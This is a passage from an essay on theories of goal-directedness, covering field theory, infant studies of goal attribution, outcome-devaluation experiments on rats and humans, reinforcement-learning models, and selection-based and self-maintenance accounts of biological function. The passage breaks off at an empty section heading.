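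It may be better to ask how wide a range of obstacles a system can overcome than to search for a sharp line. A marble rolling down the side of a bowl will stop at a level ridge, even if the ridge has a gap a few centimetres away. A thermostat can't do anything about a broken boiler, whereas a cold person might shiver, put on a coat or light a fire. The two rooms at 20 degrees in the earlier example can be ranked in the same way, since one recovered only from a change in its temperature, while the other also recovered from an open window.

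We can rank systems in this way without knowing how they produce their behaviour. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they appear to study the ground first. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning. The spider picks its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. On the behavioural view, this doesn't count against the spider having a goal, because the rule gets it round the obstacle. But the ranking has no natural cut-off between systems that have goals and systems that don't, and it still includes the marble, near the bottom.

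### Direction from a surrounding field

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to a small degree. In their field theory, a field is a large physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and directs it, as the sound of a ship's engines directs a homing torpedo. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, the torpedo is still within the sound and can turn back, which explains its persistence. It can also start from anywhere within the sound, which explains its plasticity. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, treat these two features as signs of goal-directedness, not its definition.

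Babcock and McShea apply the theory to a bacterium looking for food. It swims in straight runs and tumbles into a random new direction between them. Runs that happen to head toward more food last longer, so on average the bacterium climbs the gradient. No part of the bacterium contains information about where the food is. That information comes from the gradient, so Babcock and McShea conclude that the direction always comes from outside the thing that moves. A field can still lie inside an organism, like the chemical gradients that guide cells in an embryo.

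Dung beetles are another example. A beetle that has made a ball of dung must roll it away from the pile in a straight line, or other beetles may steal it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe an experiment in which researchers put small shields on the beetles' heads to block their view of the night sky. Those beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept a straight course. An account of only the beetles' nerves and legs would leave out the Milky Way, which they were using to steer.

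The theory allows for degrees of goal-directedness by counting levels of nested fields. The ball is a uniform object inside one field, while the beetle contains fields within fields, such as those that control its hormones and growth, and has many such systems working in parallel. The theory still counts a great deal as goal-directed, including hurricanes and, according to McShea (2023), most evolutionary trends. Babcock and McShea reply that their concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which scientists find useful. That is true, but people call a thing goal-directed to distinguish it from other things, and nobody says that a thing has a mechanism for that purpose.

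It is also unclear whether a field determines the goal. The Milky Way keeps a beetle's path straight as the beetle leaves the pile, but it would do so equally well on the way back. The same chemical gradient can attract one species of bacterium and repel another. Babcock and McShea agree that the internal mechanism is essential and that a field does not direct most of the things in it. If so, the goal depends on both the field and the mechanism, which makes field theory a constitutive model that includes the surroundings rather than a view about behaviour alone.

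### Missing goals and rival goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues. They had defined a goal as a relation to another object, but a cat may wait at a mouse hole that has no mouse in it. The cat then has no mouse to be related to or to receive signals from. Okasha uses cases like this, such as a salmon whose home stream has dried up, to argue that feedback alone can't define goal-directedness.

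One reply is that the cat would pounce if there were a mouse. But such conditionals can mislead, as the example of the dog that no longer wants to leave the cave showed. Another reply, from field theory, is that a torpedo chasing a decoy is directed at the source of a real sound, so its goal is not missing. But this replaces the ship with a different goal, and it does not help with a cat that is there only because it remembers yesterday's mouse.

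A better reply is that persistence and plasticity are patterns over many occasions. Cats that wait at mouse holes often catch mice, and one empty hole doesn't change that. This reply works for the cat and the salmon, but not for goals that nobody ever reaches. People who searched for the fountain of youth never found it, so they never showed a pattern of reaching it from different starting points. Their behaviour shows that they kept searching, and we know what they were searching for because they told one another.

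Another objection is that the same behaviour fits several goals. A torpedo closing on a ship is also closing on the ship's engine and on the loudest point in the water. The behavioural view has a good answer, which is to test the system under new conditions where the candidate goals would require different behaviour. Experiments with a lamp showed that plankton follow the light rather than the depth, and moving the cheese showed that the maze program was heading for the corner rather than the cheese.

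The method works less well for outcomes close to the system's own sensors. Suppose a torpedo steers by keeping the sound equally loud in two microphones. It will follow a ship, a decoy or a loudspeaker, so "equal sound in both microphones" will fit all its behaviour better than "hit the ship". Likewise, judged by behaviour alone, the thermostat in the afternoon sun has the goal of keeping its metal strip at a certain temperature, and it has made no mistake in letting the room get cold. Bedau similarly objects that a faulty system would count as directed at whatever wrong state it keeps returning to.

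### Infants and the jumping circle

Psychologists have found that infants can tell when behaviour looks goal-directed, which can help researchers investigate whether the concept of a goal depends on the concept of a mind. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) used the fact that infants look less at a scene they have seen repeatedly and longer when something surprises them.

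Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, give a simplified account of the design. One group of infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a barrier and touch a large circle. A control group watched the same jump with no barrier in the way. Both groups then watched two scenes without a barrier, one in which the small circle jumped as before and one in which it went straight to the large circle.

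The infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, even though the jump was already familiar. If they had been responding only to new movements, they should have looked longer at the straight path. The control group looked equally long at both scenes, so infants don't simply find jumping more interesting.

The "intentional stance" in the study's title is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely, two of the study's authors, later defended a more modest reading. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they propose that infants take a "teleological stance", which relates an action, an outcome and the physical obstacles in the way. The outcome explains the action only if the action is the most efficient way of reaching it.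 For example, jumping is efficient only if there is a barrier to clear.

The infant can reason this way without attributing a mind to the circle. It has to represent the obstacle and the outcome, but need not think that the circle represents them. Similarly, in Csibra and Gergely's example, we can say that a chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side" without adding that it wanted to be there. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children start attributing beliefs and desires later, when they have to make sense of people who are pretending or acting on mistaken beliefs.

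Some evidence supports this. Nine-month-olds responded in the same way, and Csibra and Gergely knew of no clear evidence of mind-reading at that age. The effect also appeared when the experimenters removed cues that the circle was alive, such as its starting to move by itself. Surian and Geraci (2020) list other studies in which infants attributed goals to a box and to a shapeless furry object. *Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference* (Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues, 2022) also cites experiments in which one-year-olds inferred an unseen goal or obstacle from the rest of the scene.

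However, an infant who attributed a desire to the circle would look at the scenes in the same way, and Csibra and Gergely admit they can't rule this out. Beier and Carey (2013) cite the 1995 study among the evidence that infants reason about agents with mental states. Csibra and Gergely proposed a test that might settle the question. Autistic children often have difficulty with tasks that involve other people's beliefs, so if they had no difficulty with the jumping circle, the ability to interpret its movement would probably be separate from the ability to reason about beliefs.

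Premack and Premack reject beliefs too, but they also reject efficiency. They think infants expect anything with a goal to be able to adjust its movements, and so expect the circle to change course once the barrier has gone. They ask what infants would make of a ball that jumps higher than it needs to, or a little man who walks backwards to his target. This is a fair objection to a strict rule that only efficient movement can show a goal, because under that rule nothing could pursue a goal badly. But the control group is a problem for the Premacks, because its infants saw the circle go to the same target every time and apparently attributed no goal to it. Efficiency explains this, since the jump served no purpose, whereas the Premacks leave it as an open empirical question.

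If either of these accounts is right, infants can think of something as having a goal before they think of it as having a mind. That counts against the suggestion, which Okasha attributes to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, that wanting is at the core of our concept of a goal and that we extend the concept to tadpoles by analogy. It isn't conclusive, because adults or biologists may end up with a different concept from the one infants start with.

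The experiment doesn't show that the things infants see as goal-directed really have goals. The circle had none, since an animator fixed its path in advance. Okasha mentions evidence that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, and suspects that scientists may too. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its stream through quite different processes, which perhaps have little in common except that they all seem purposeful to us.

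But a cartoon can also mislead viewers about which objects are heavy, even though weight is not something viewers project. The infants could only watch the circle. If they had been able to put a new barrier in its path, the circle would have kept to the animator's route, whereas the rat swam to the food when its maze was flooded.

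## Goals as outcomes that the system represents

The rat that swam to its food through a flooded maze had never practised swimming there. It had presumably learned something in training about the food and where it was. On the representational view, an internal state that stands for the food gives the rat its goal. This is a constitutive claim, so two systems could behave identically even if only one had a goal.

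### What a represented goal explains

Suppose a woman goes to the fridge for milk, unaware that her flatmate finished it last night. Her thought of the milk gives the trip its goal, as the thought of health did for the person exercising. The representational view also explains her mistake, since she represents the fridge as containing milk and it doesn't. If her flatmate then calls out that there is a carton in the car, she will go outside instead. The carton was already there, so she changes her route because her belief has changed, while her goal stays the same.

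Human behaviour is also a problem for the behavioural view because, as Okasha points out, it often lacks persistence. People may give up a goal when they run into a difficulty, but they still had the goal until then. He suspects that theorists count human action as goal-directed because of the thoughts behind it, rather than because it closely resembles the regulation of body temperature.

Woodfield (1976), in *Teleology*, defended a version of this view at length. He sorted rival theories by whether they identify a goal from the outward form of behaviour alone or must also refer to something inside the system. He favoured the second kind and put wanting at the core of the concept of a goal.

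Woodfield held, roughly, that a person acts for a purpose when she acts because she believes that the action will contribute to some outcome and that the outcome is good. In *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, Nissen (1984) objects that this is really two theories, because "good" has to mean "desired" when the analysis covers purposes and "beneficial" when it covers biological functions. Nissen also denies that people desire all their goals. Someone filling in a tax return, for example, has the goal of finishing it but may have no desire to. Woodfield could answer that she wants to finish in the thin sense of being set on it. That answer is probably right, but it makes "wanting" mean little more than representing the finished return as something to bring about.

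The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. Someone who walks past the fridge may not want milk, or may want it but think there is none. To identify an animal's goal, an experimenter therefore has to change its desires but not its beliefs, or vice versa.

### A test for beliefs and desires in animals

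In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that scientists should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they defended this proposal against Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who thought it neglected animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

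Behaviour in the wild can look purposeful. Okasha describes the piping plover, a bird that draws predators away from its chicks by pretending to have a broken wing. The plover adjusts its performance to the predator's position and movements. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau concluded that the bird wants to lead the intruder away. Heyes and Dickinson answer such arguments by saying that evolution has fitted animals' reactions to their usual surroundings, so even an unthinking reaction will look rational there. To tell such a reaction from purposeful behaviour, a researcher has to put the animal somewhere that the usual connections don't hold.

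Their example is a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal means food is coming. It pecks at the signal, although it has never needed to peck to get the food. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. The bird keeps pecking, and getting nothing, until the signal no longer predicts food and stops attracting it. Once the pigeon stops pecking, the food returns and the pigeon starts pecking again. One bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and the pattern can continue indefinitely.

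Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might keep believing that its action works, because it still sometimes gets food. In a similar experiment, chicks that approached a food bowl got food about 30 per cent of the time. But the pigeon starts pecking again because of food that arrives when it *doesn't* peck. A bird that believed pecking produced food would have no reason to respond to that food by pecking.

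Neuroscientists use a similar standard. In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014) call an action goal-directed only if the animal knows what the action causes in its present circumstances and selects the action using an internal representation of the desired outcome.

Okasha thinks it is too demanding to require that an animal be able to learn what its actions cause before we say it represents a goal. An animal might remember where the water is and walk there when it's thirsty, yet be unable to learn what a lever does. Heyes and Dickinson would ask how anyone could know that the memory is about water for the animal, not just for the scientist describing it, unless it guides behaviour that makes sense given its content. If an animal can learn what its actions cause, that is good evidence that it represents a goal, but the lack of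 this ability is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Heyes and Dickinson themselves give an example of a misleading failure. If rats learn to work for sugar water while hungry and then become thirsty, one would expect their desire for it, and so their behaviour, to change. Their behaviour does change, but only if they have previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that the rats had no desires.

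### Changing what the food is worth

The test with the disliked pellets goes back to *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and got another free, regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer produced food, and those averse to the earned food pressed it less than the others.

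The free food was an important control. All the rats had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain why one group pressed less. A link between the food and the place can't explain it either, because the result was the same in a second experiment that alternated the two foods within every session. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Other experimenters used each rat as its own comparison. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016), rats pressed two levers, each for a different food, and then ate their fill of one of the foods. For the next five minutes they could press both levers, but neither delivered anything. The rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten, whether or not they had earlier received cocaine. General fullness or sleepiness would have reduced pressing on both levers.

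Training can weaken this sensitivity. In 1982, Adams reported that rats adjusted their pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. This became the standard evidence that repetition turns actions into habits, but the effect doesn't always occur. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, and long training didn't produce a habit in Bouton's rats when the tones brought food only some of the time.

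The rats with habits had probably come to dislike the food, even though they kept pressing the lever. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. Illness reduced the number of pellets they ate, but when pressing produced no food, they pressed as much as healthy rats and still chose the right lever. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the others, so their dislike affected their pressing only after the pellets arrived.

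The companion test, which breaks the link between the action and the food, is called contingency degradation. Psychologists measure the link by comparing two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in one out of 20 seconds in which it presses, and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter starts giving free pellets in one out of 20 seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero, although pressing still produces pellets as often as before. The rat might then press less just because the free food keeps it busy at the tray, so careful experimenters train two actions with different foods and give away only one of the foods. If only the action trained with the free food declines, time spent at the tray can't be the reason.

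### Goals and habits in the brain

The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. In experiments published in 2004 and 2005, Henry Yin, Bernard Balleine and colleagues damaged different parts of it in rats. After training that made lever pressing a habit in other rats, those with damage to the upper outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, still pressed less for a food they had come to dislike. Damage to the upper inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, had the opposite effect: rats kept pressing for the disliked food even after training that normally leaves them sensitive to its value, and they failed to adjust when pressing no longer affected whether food came. Clumsiness or a general lack of motivation is a poor explanation for these results, because each kind of damage removed one pattern of behaviour and spared the other.

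Human brains seem to have a similar division. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviews scans of people who had to stop responding for rewards that had lost their value. People did better if they had strong connections between the caudate, which roughly corresponds to the rat's dorsomedial striatum, and a region at the front of the brain. They did worse if they had strong connections between the back of the putamen, the counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, and an area that prepares movements. These are correlations, but they match the effects of the damage in rats.

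These experiments are good evidence for a constitutive distinction between lever presses that look alike during training, but they don't show that the dorsomedial striatum contains the goal. Verschure and colleagues argue that the brain has no "goal nucleus" and that goal-directed choice depends on perception, motivation and memory working together.

### The difficulty of giving people habits

Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people insensitive to the value of what their actions produce. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and some for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. The people trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

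De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to the left or right wrist. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode and told the students so. Responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 per cent on average, against 2 per cent for the connected one, and the extra practice made no reliable difference. In a version with unpleasant noises, 72 people had up to 96 trials per signal over two days, and responses to the harmless signal fell by 79 per cent. In another experiment, people earned coins, some of which lost their value in a "stock market crash". Responses practised 160 times were no more habitual than those practised 32 times. The remaining two attempts repeated Tricomi's task.

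Ninety-six trials are very few compared with years of locking the same front door, but the failures still affect how to interpret the test. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or weak control by goals, and the test's single score can't distinguish the two. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do this, and de Wit and colleagues think weak control by goals may be the reason.

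Two teams that repeated Tricomi's experiment found no effect of longer training either, but most people went on pressing for the snack after only one day. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits almost immediately. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they used money. One group completed two blocks of training in a day and another completed 12 blocks over three days, with gold bars and diamonds as rewards. All 107 participants then read that acquiring gold would now reduce their earnings.

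Longer training again made no difference, and most people adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions, judging by how pleasant they rated the gold afterwards. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier teams' data and similarly found that people kept pressing if eating the snack hadn't put them off it much. Many of the apparent habits were probably actions aimed at a goal that the experimenters wrongly thought they had removed.

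People do have habits, but they can usually override them. When experimenters force people to respond very quickly, they make an old response that they avoid when they have more time. A few newer methods seem to work without that pressure. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a mobile game that people played in daily life, and found that habits increased with training. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in about an hour, although the experimenters had to exclude 30 to 50 per cent of participants. Changing the contingency between response and reward has been less successful. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) didn't detect habits even with a severe version of the test, in which responding prevents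 the reward.

### Pursuing reward without representing an outcome

In reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from rewards, computer scientists can describe precisely how a system could work for food without having the food in mind. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, explain that a model-based learner learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and uses it to plan. A model-free learner has no such model and learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation.

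A very simple model-free learner could keep a single number, Q, for pressing the lever. After each press it moves Q halfway toward the reward it has just received:

new Q = Q + 0.5 × (reward − Q)

If a pellet counts as 1, Q goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875, and eventually gets very close to 1. The learner presses as long as Q is higher than the number for doing anything else. If the learner then gets sick from pellets away from the lever, Q doesn't change, because the learner isn't pressing. Back at the lever, it presses as readily as before. When no food comes, Q halves with each press, just as it would if the pellets were still delicious. If the presses start producing pellets that now count as −1, Q drops from 1 to 0 and then to −0.5, and the pressing soon stops. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* behaved this way.

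A model-based learner would store two facts, for example that nine presses in ten bring a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. From these it can work out that a press is worth 0.9. After the illness it changes the worth of a pellet to −1, and it can then work out that a press is worth −0.9 before touching the lever again.

Q represents, at most, how rewarding pressing the lever has been, not what the reward was. If one lever earns pellets and another earns equally rewarding sugar water, the model-free learner stores two equal values but no record of which food goes with which lever. It can therefore get better at obtaining food without representing food. Han and colleagues make the same distinction when they reserve "reward" for a quantity to maximise and "goal" for a state to reach. "It maximises reward" may be an excellent regulatory model of such a learner, but it doesn't identify a goal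 that the learner represents.

It is less certain that real habits are model-free. An exploratory analysis in the mobile game study found that people who relied more on model-free learning were *more* sensitive to the value of the outcome, while model-based learning was related to neither pattern. Verschure and colleagues consider a strict division between the two misleading, because even a model-free learner needs some way to sort situations into kinds, which they also regard as a model.

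Han and colleagues built a simulated robot in which one network produces both habitual and goal-directed behaviour. For habits, the network draws a pair of numbers at random from a fixed distribution. For goal-directed action, it searches for a pair that it predicts will lead to the desired view. Han and colleagues call this pair the robot's "intention", but this label is not evidence that the robot has an intention in the ordinary sense. The evidence that the robot represents a goal is that it can use a description of a state it has not yet reached to choose its actions.

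### What else could pass the test

An animal might pass the devaluation test without consulting a goal. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. Straight after drinking the sugar water, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected straight after drinking performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as much.

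A rat that was thinking about where the sequence led should have lost interest in both actions. Balleine and colleagues propose that actions close to the food are influenced by a simpler process, like the one that made Pavlov's dogs salivate, in which the expectation of food directly stimulates whatever the animal does next. Illness weakens that stimulation, so the later action declines. The earlier action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar again after being ill, and this second taste had no further effect on the later action. It seems that a rat has to discover by tasting that it no longer likes the sugar before it stops performing the earlier action.

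Small details of the apparatus can therefore matter a great deal. In many experiments the rat has to push a flap to reach the food, so pressing the lever is the earlier of two steps. When Balleine and others removed the flap, a change in the rats' hunger affected their pressing without their tasting the food again. A devaluation effect is weak evidence of a represented goal if the action is right next to the food, but better evidence if the action comes earlier, because the rat then has to combine what it learned from the taste with what it knows about the sequence.

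Even a rat that passes the devaluation test need not be planning. A learner could keep a running record of which outcomes usually follow each action, which computer scientists call a successor representation, and separately record the value of each outcome. It would pass the test at once, because lowering the value of pellets lowers the value of every action that leads to them. But if someone blocked the usual path between the lever and the food, it would have to relearn its record, while a planner could find another way immediately. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) gives another example of how little the test may require. In its simulations, after 25 sessions of training, the modeller produces a devaluation effect just by changing the stored value of eating one food from 1 to −1.

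All these mechanisms except the Pavlovian one need an internal state for the particular food, separate from the number that measures how good the food is. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that animals represent outcomes than that they reason or plan. The thought of a pellet might arouse disgust and stop the animal from pressing, without any inference from "I want food" and "pressing produces it". This is why Heyes and Dickinson also require evidence that the animal responds to what its action causes.

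Some philosophers would deny that even this shows a desire. Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Okasha replies that if inner representations cause much of what people do, it is reasonable to expect the same in some other animals, given evolutionary continuity and the similarities between their brains and ours. That seems right, although it supports attributing desires to the rat more than to the robot.

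### Whether a dial is a represented goal

Okasha describes one way a system can produce goal-directed behaviour. The system compares its actual state with an inner state that represents the goal, then changes the actual state to match. The version of Room B with a dial appears to do this. If so, it has a represented goal, and the version with the motorised valve does not.

A constitutive view can accept that result, but then a system can very easily count as representing a goal. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, explains why many people resist this. He replaces the claim that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit with the statement that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. That one mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, without mentioning 68 as a goal. We can't do the same for a woman who wants milk. She might open the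 fridge, go out to the car or ask a neighbour, and these actions have no common mechanism that we could describe without mentioning the milk.

The dial also does not clearly meet the requirement that a representation can be wrong. If the room stays at 18 degrees when the dial is set to 20, the target is unmet, but an unmet target is not a misrepresentation. If the numbers on the dial are two degrees out, they are wrong only for the people who read them, since the thermostat would work the same way without them.

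The thermostat fails the neuroscientists' test more clearly. If an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake, it will keep chilling a cold room for as long as the power lasts, because its switching doesn't depend on any knowledge of what switching does. By contrast, the pigeon that lost its food by pecking stopped for a while. The thermostat also has no way to learn that 20 degrees is no longer worth having, whereas the rat can learn that it no longer likes sugar.

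A dial can count as a represented goal only in the thin sense that it is a set point. Accepting that sense removes most of the representational view's appeal, because a dial doesn't explain how a system could change its means when its beliefs change. The richer sense does explain this, but it excludes most of what biologists call goal-directed. To include a tadpole, we would have to accept that its genes represent the adult frog, which Okasha considers more controversial than the claim that brain states represent the world.

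## Goals that come from natural selection or from self-maintenance

A tadpole's development can go wrong, as when it grows an extra leg, even though nothing in the tadpole clearly represents the adult frog. To call the extra leg a mistake, we need a standard to judge the tadpole by. One account bases this standard on the tadpole's ancestry and another on the way its body keeps itself alive, and neither requires a represented goal. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, point out that both accounts share a structure in which a thing exists partly because of its own effects or those of things like it. This loop takes many generations in natural selection but runs within a single life in self-maintenance.

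### Teleonomy

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could say that a swallow flies south to reach somewhere warm without implying that evolution itself has a goal. Ernst Mayr later developed a theory of teleonomy, which Okasha sets out. For Mayr, a teleonomic process follows a program that evolved by natural selection, and it stops when it reaches its endpoint. The program exists before the process starts, so the endpoint doesn't have to cause anything. The program consists mainly of instructions in DNA, though Mayr allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify.

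A salmon's journey to its home stream and the cell division that produces eggs and sperm are both teleonomic in this sense, and neither needs an intention. Mayr put deliberate action in a separate category, which he thought was common among mammals and birds. Unlike Rosenblueth and his colleagues, he thought negative feedback makes teleonomic processes more precise but does not give them their goal.

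Nagel objected that evolution also programmed the knee jerk, which doesn't seem to have a goal. It is also unclear what it means for DNA to encode an endpoint. If the tadpole's genes encode the frog by representing it, Mayr's theory is a version of the representational view and depends on the same controversial claim about genes. If the genes merely cause a frog to develop, we still need a reason to call the frog the goal rather than the dead frog that comes later.

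### Functions from a history of selection

Many philosophers kept Mayr's appeal to evolutionary history but dropped his idea of a program. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is to do Z if the thing is there because it does Z and Z happens because the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because of the pumping, not the noise, so pumping is the heart's function.

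Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. In a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices gas leaking from a hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but knocking him out is not its function.

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Justin Garson avoid this result by specifying what kind of "because" they mean. On their selected-effects accounts, the function of a trait is the effect that led selection to favour earlier copies of it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited such hearts. The leak has no ancestors, so it has no function. A diseased heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one, so it still has the function of pumping even if it can't pump. A doctor can therefore call it faulty and not merely unusual, even though nobody decided what hearts were for.

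The three differ over how far to extend the idea. Neander concentrated on the functions biologists attribute to organs, while Millikan included anything that gets copied, even words. Garson allows for selection within one lifetime, as when a brain keeps some connections between nerve cells and loses others.

A trait's function is still not an organism's goal. Okasha notes that we can restate the goal of a migration as the swallow's own goal in flying south, but we can't always do this with functions. The swallow's liver has functions, but the swallow isn't aiming at any of them. A behaviour's goal and function can also differ, as with the plankton that follow the light. Wright thought that the function could also be a later consequence of the goal, but Okasha finds this less clear. If flying south gets the swallow to a warm place with insects that keep it alive, then selection favoured both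 reaching warmth and finding insects, and which of these we call the function is partly a matter of convention.

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that, outside of minds, an organism's "goals" are just the outcomes that selection favoured in its ancestors, and that being goal-directed is the same as being adapted.

Deriving goals from natural selection works fairly well for behaviour that used to help and now does harm. DiFrisco and Gawne mention insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water. Their ancestors left offspring by laying eggs in water, so that is what the behaviour is for, and an insect that lays on a car bonnet is making a mistake. But the insect is guided by how the surface looks, and the bonnet has the look it was searching for. We can therefore infer from its ancestry what the behaviour is supposed to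 achieve, but not what the insect is tracking. It is also unclear how long a behaviour keeps its function once it has become useless. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only recent selection, which would eventually allow the function to lapse.

An organism with no ancestry is harder for selected-effects accounts to handle. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. On these accounts, the copy's heart has no function and can't malfunction. Millikan and Neander accept this. They think functions depend on history, much as a banknote's authenticity does, since even an exact copy is a forgery. This seems reasonable for the heart but much less convincing for goals, since an accidental copy of the rat in the flooded maze would swim to the food just as the original did.

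Nobody will ever meet such a rat, so a defender may set the case aside. But Mossio and Bich also mention a real possibility that raises the opposite problem. Bedau has suggested that some crystals reproduce, vary and pass on their variations, in which case natural selection acts on them. A crystal with a suitable ancestry would then have functions and, on DiFrisco and Gawne's view, goals too.

### How a body keeps itself going

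Mossio and Bich think the selection account starts too late, because selection can favour some organisms over others only if those organisms can already stay alive and reproduce. They therefore look for goals in that ability. They start from Kant's example of a tree whose parts sustain one another, but they treat purpose as a fact about the tree rather than, as Kant did, a rule for people who study trees.

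The self-maintenance account distinguishes processes from constraints. A process is a change in matter or energy, such as blood flowing or sugar breaking down. A constraint is a structure that affects a process but stays the same while the process happens. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction and is intact at the end of it. Over a longer period the enzyme breaks down, and the cell has to make another.

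Cuciniello applies this to the heart and lungs. The heart is a constraint during a single heartbeat because it drives the blood without noticeably changing. The lungs are a constraint on gas exchange during a single breath. Over months, both organs wear out, and the body has to renew their material. The lungs can renew theirs only with the blood the heart pumps, and the heart can renew its own only with the oxygen the lungs take in. So each organ constrains a process that helps to maintain the other.

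A set of constraints has *closure* if each one depends on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. In a real body the set has many more than two members, including the blood vessels, the gut and the liver. Today's heartbeats help to maintain the lungs, which will supply oxygen to the heart tomorrow, so no event has to cause itself.

Rain feeds rivers, rivers fill the sea, and the sea gives rise to clouds that bring more rain, so a river exists partly because of its own effects. Some philosophers conclude that the water cycle has a purpose. Mossio and Bich disagree, because they think this loop lacks closure: the slope of the ground constrains the river, and the cycle doesn't produce that slope. The river does deepen its bed, but the cycle would continue if it didn't. They leave open whether simpler physical patterns that sustain themselves might have closure, and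 they accept that an ecosystem could.

Mossio and Bich say that the goal of a system with closure is its own existence, or more exactly the conditions of its existence that it helps to maintain. The function of each part is its contribution to that goal. They also think this gives the parts a standard to meet, because an organism, for example, would cease to exist if its heart stopped pumping. Cuciniello notes that philosophers still dispute this last step. A candle flame will go out if it stops melting wax, but few people would say that the flame ought to melt wax. Mossio and Bich can reply that the flame doesn't make its own wick. That explains why the flame lacks closure, but not why a part of a system with closure ought to do what keeps the system in existence.

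The two accounts have different implications for the same animals. If self-maintenance is enough for having goals, the accidental copy of Davidson has them, since its heart and lungs sustain each other from the first minute. Cuciniello considers a goat born with two legs that manages to live. It is defective by the standard of its ancestry but may be doing fine by the standard of self-maintenance.

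The small marsupial *Antechinus* is a more awkward case for Mossio and Bich. DiFrisco and Gawne report that the males mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season, while males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. Selection easily explains why mating is a goal for the males. But if an animal's goal is its own continued existence, a male that mates this way is working against his goal. Some defenders of the account extend the self-maintaining system across generations, so that producing offspring counts as maintaining it. That solves the problem, but it assigns the goal to a lineage, as Mossio and Bich think the selection account does.

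### Regulation and the lac operon

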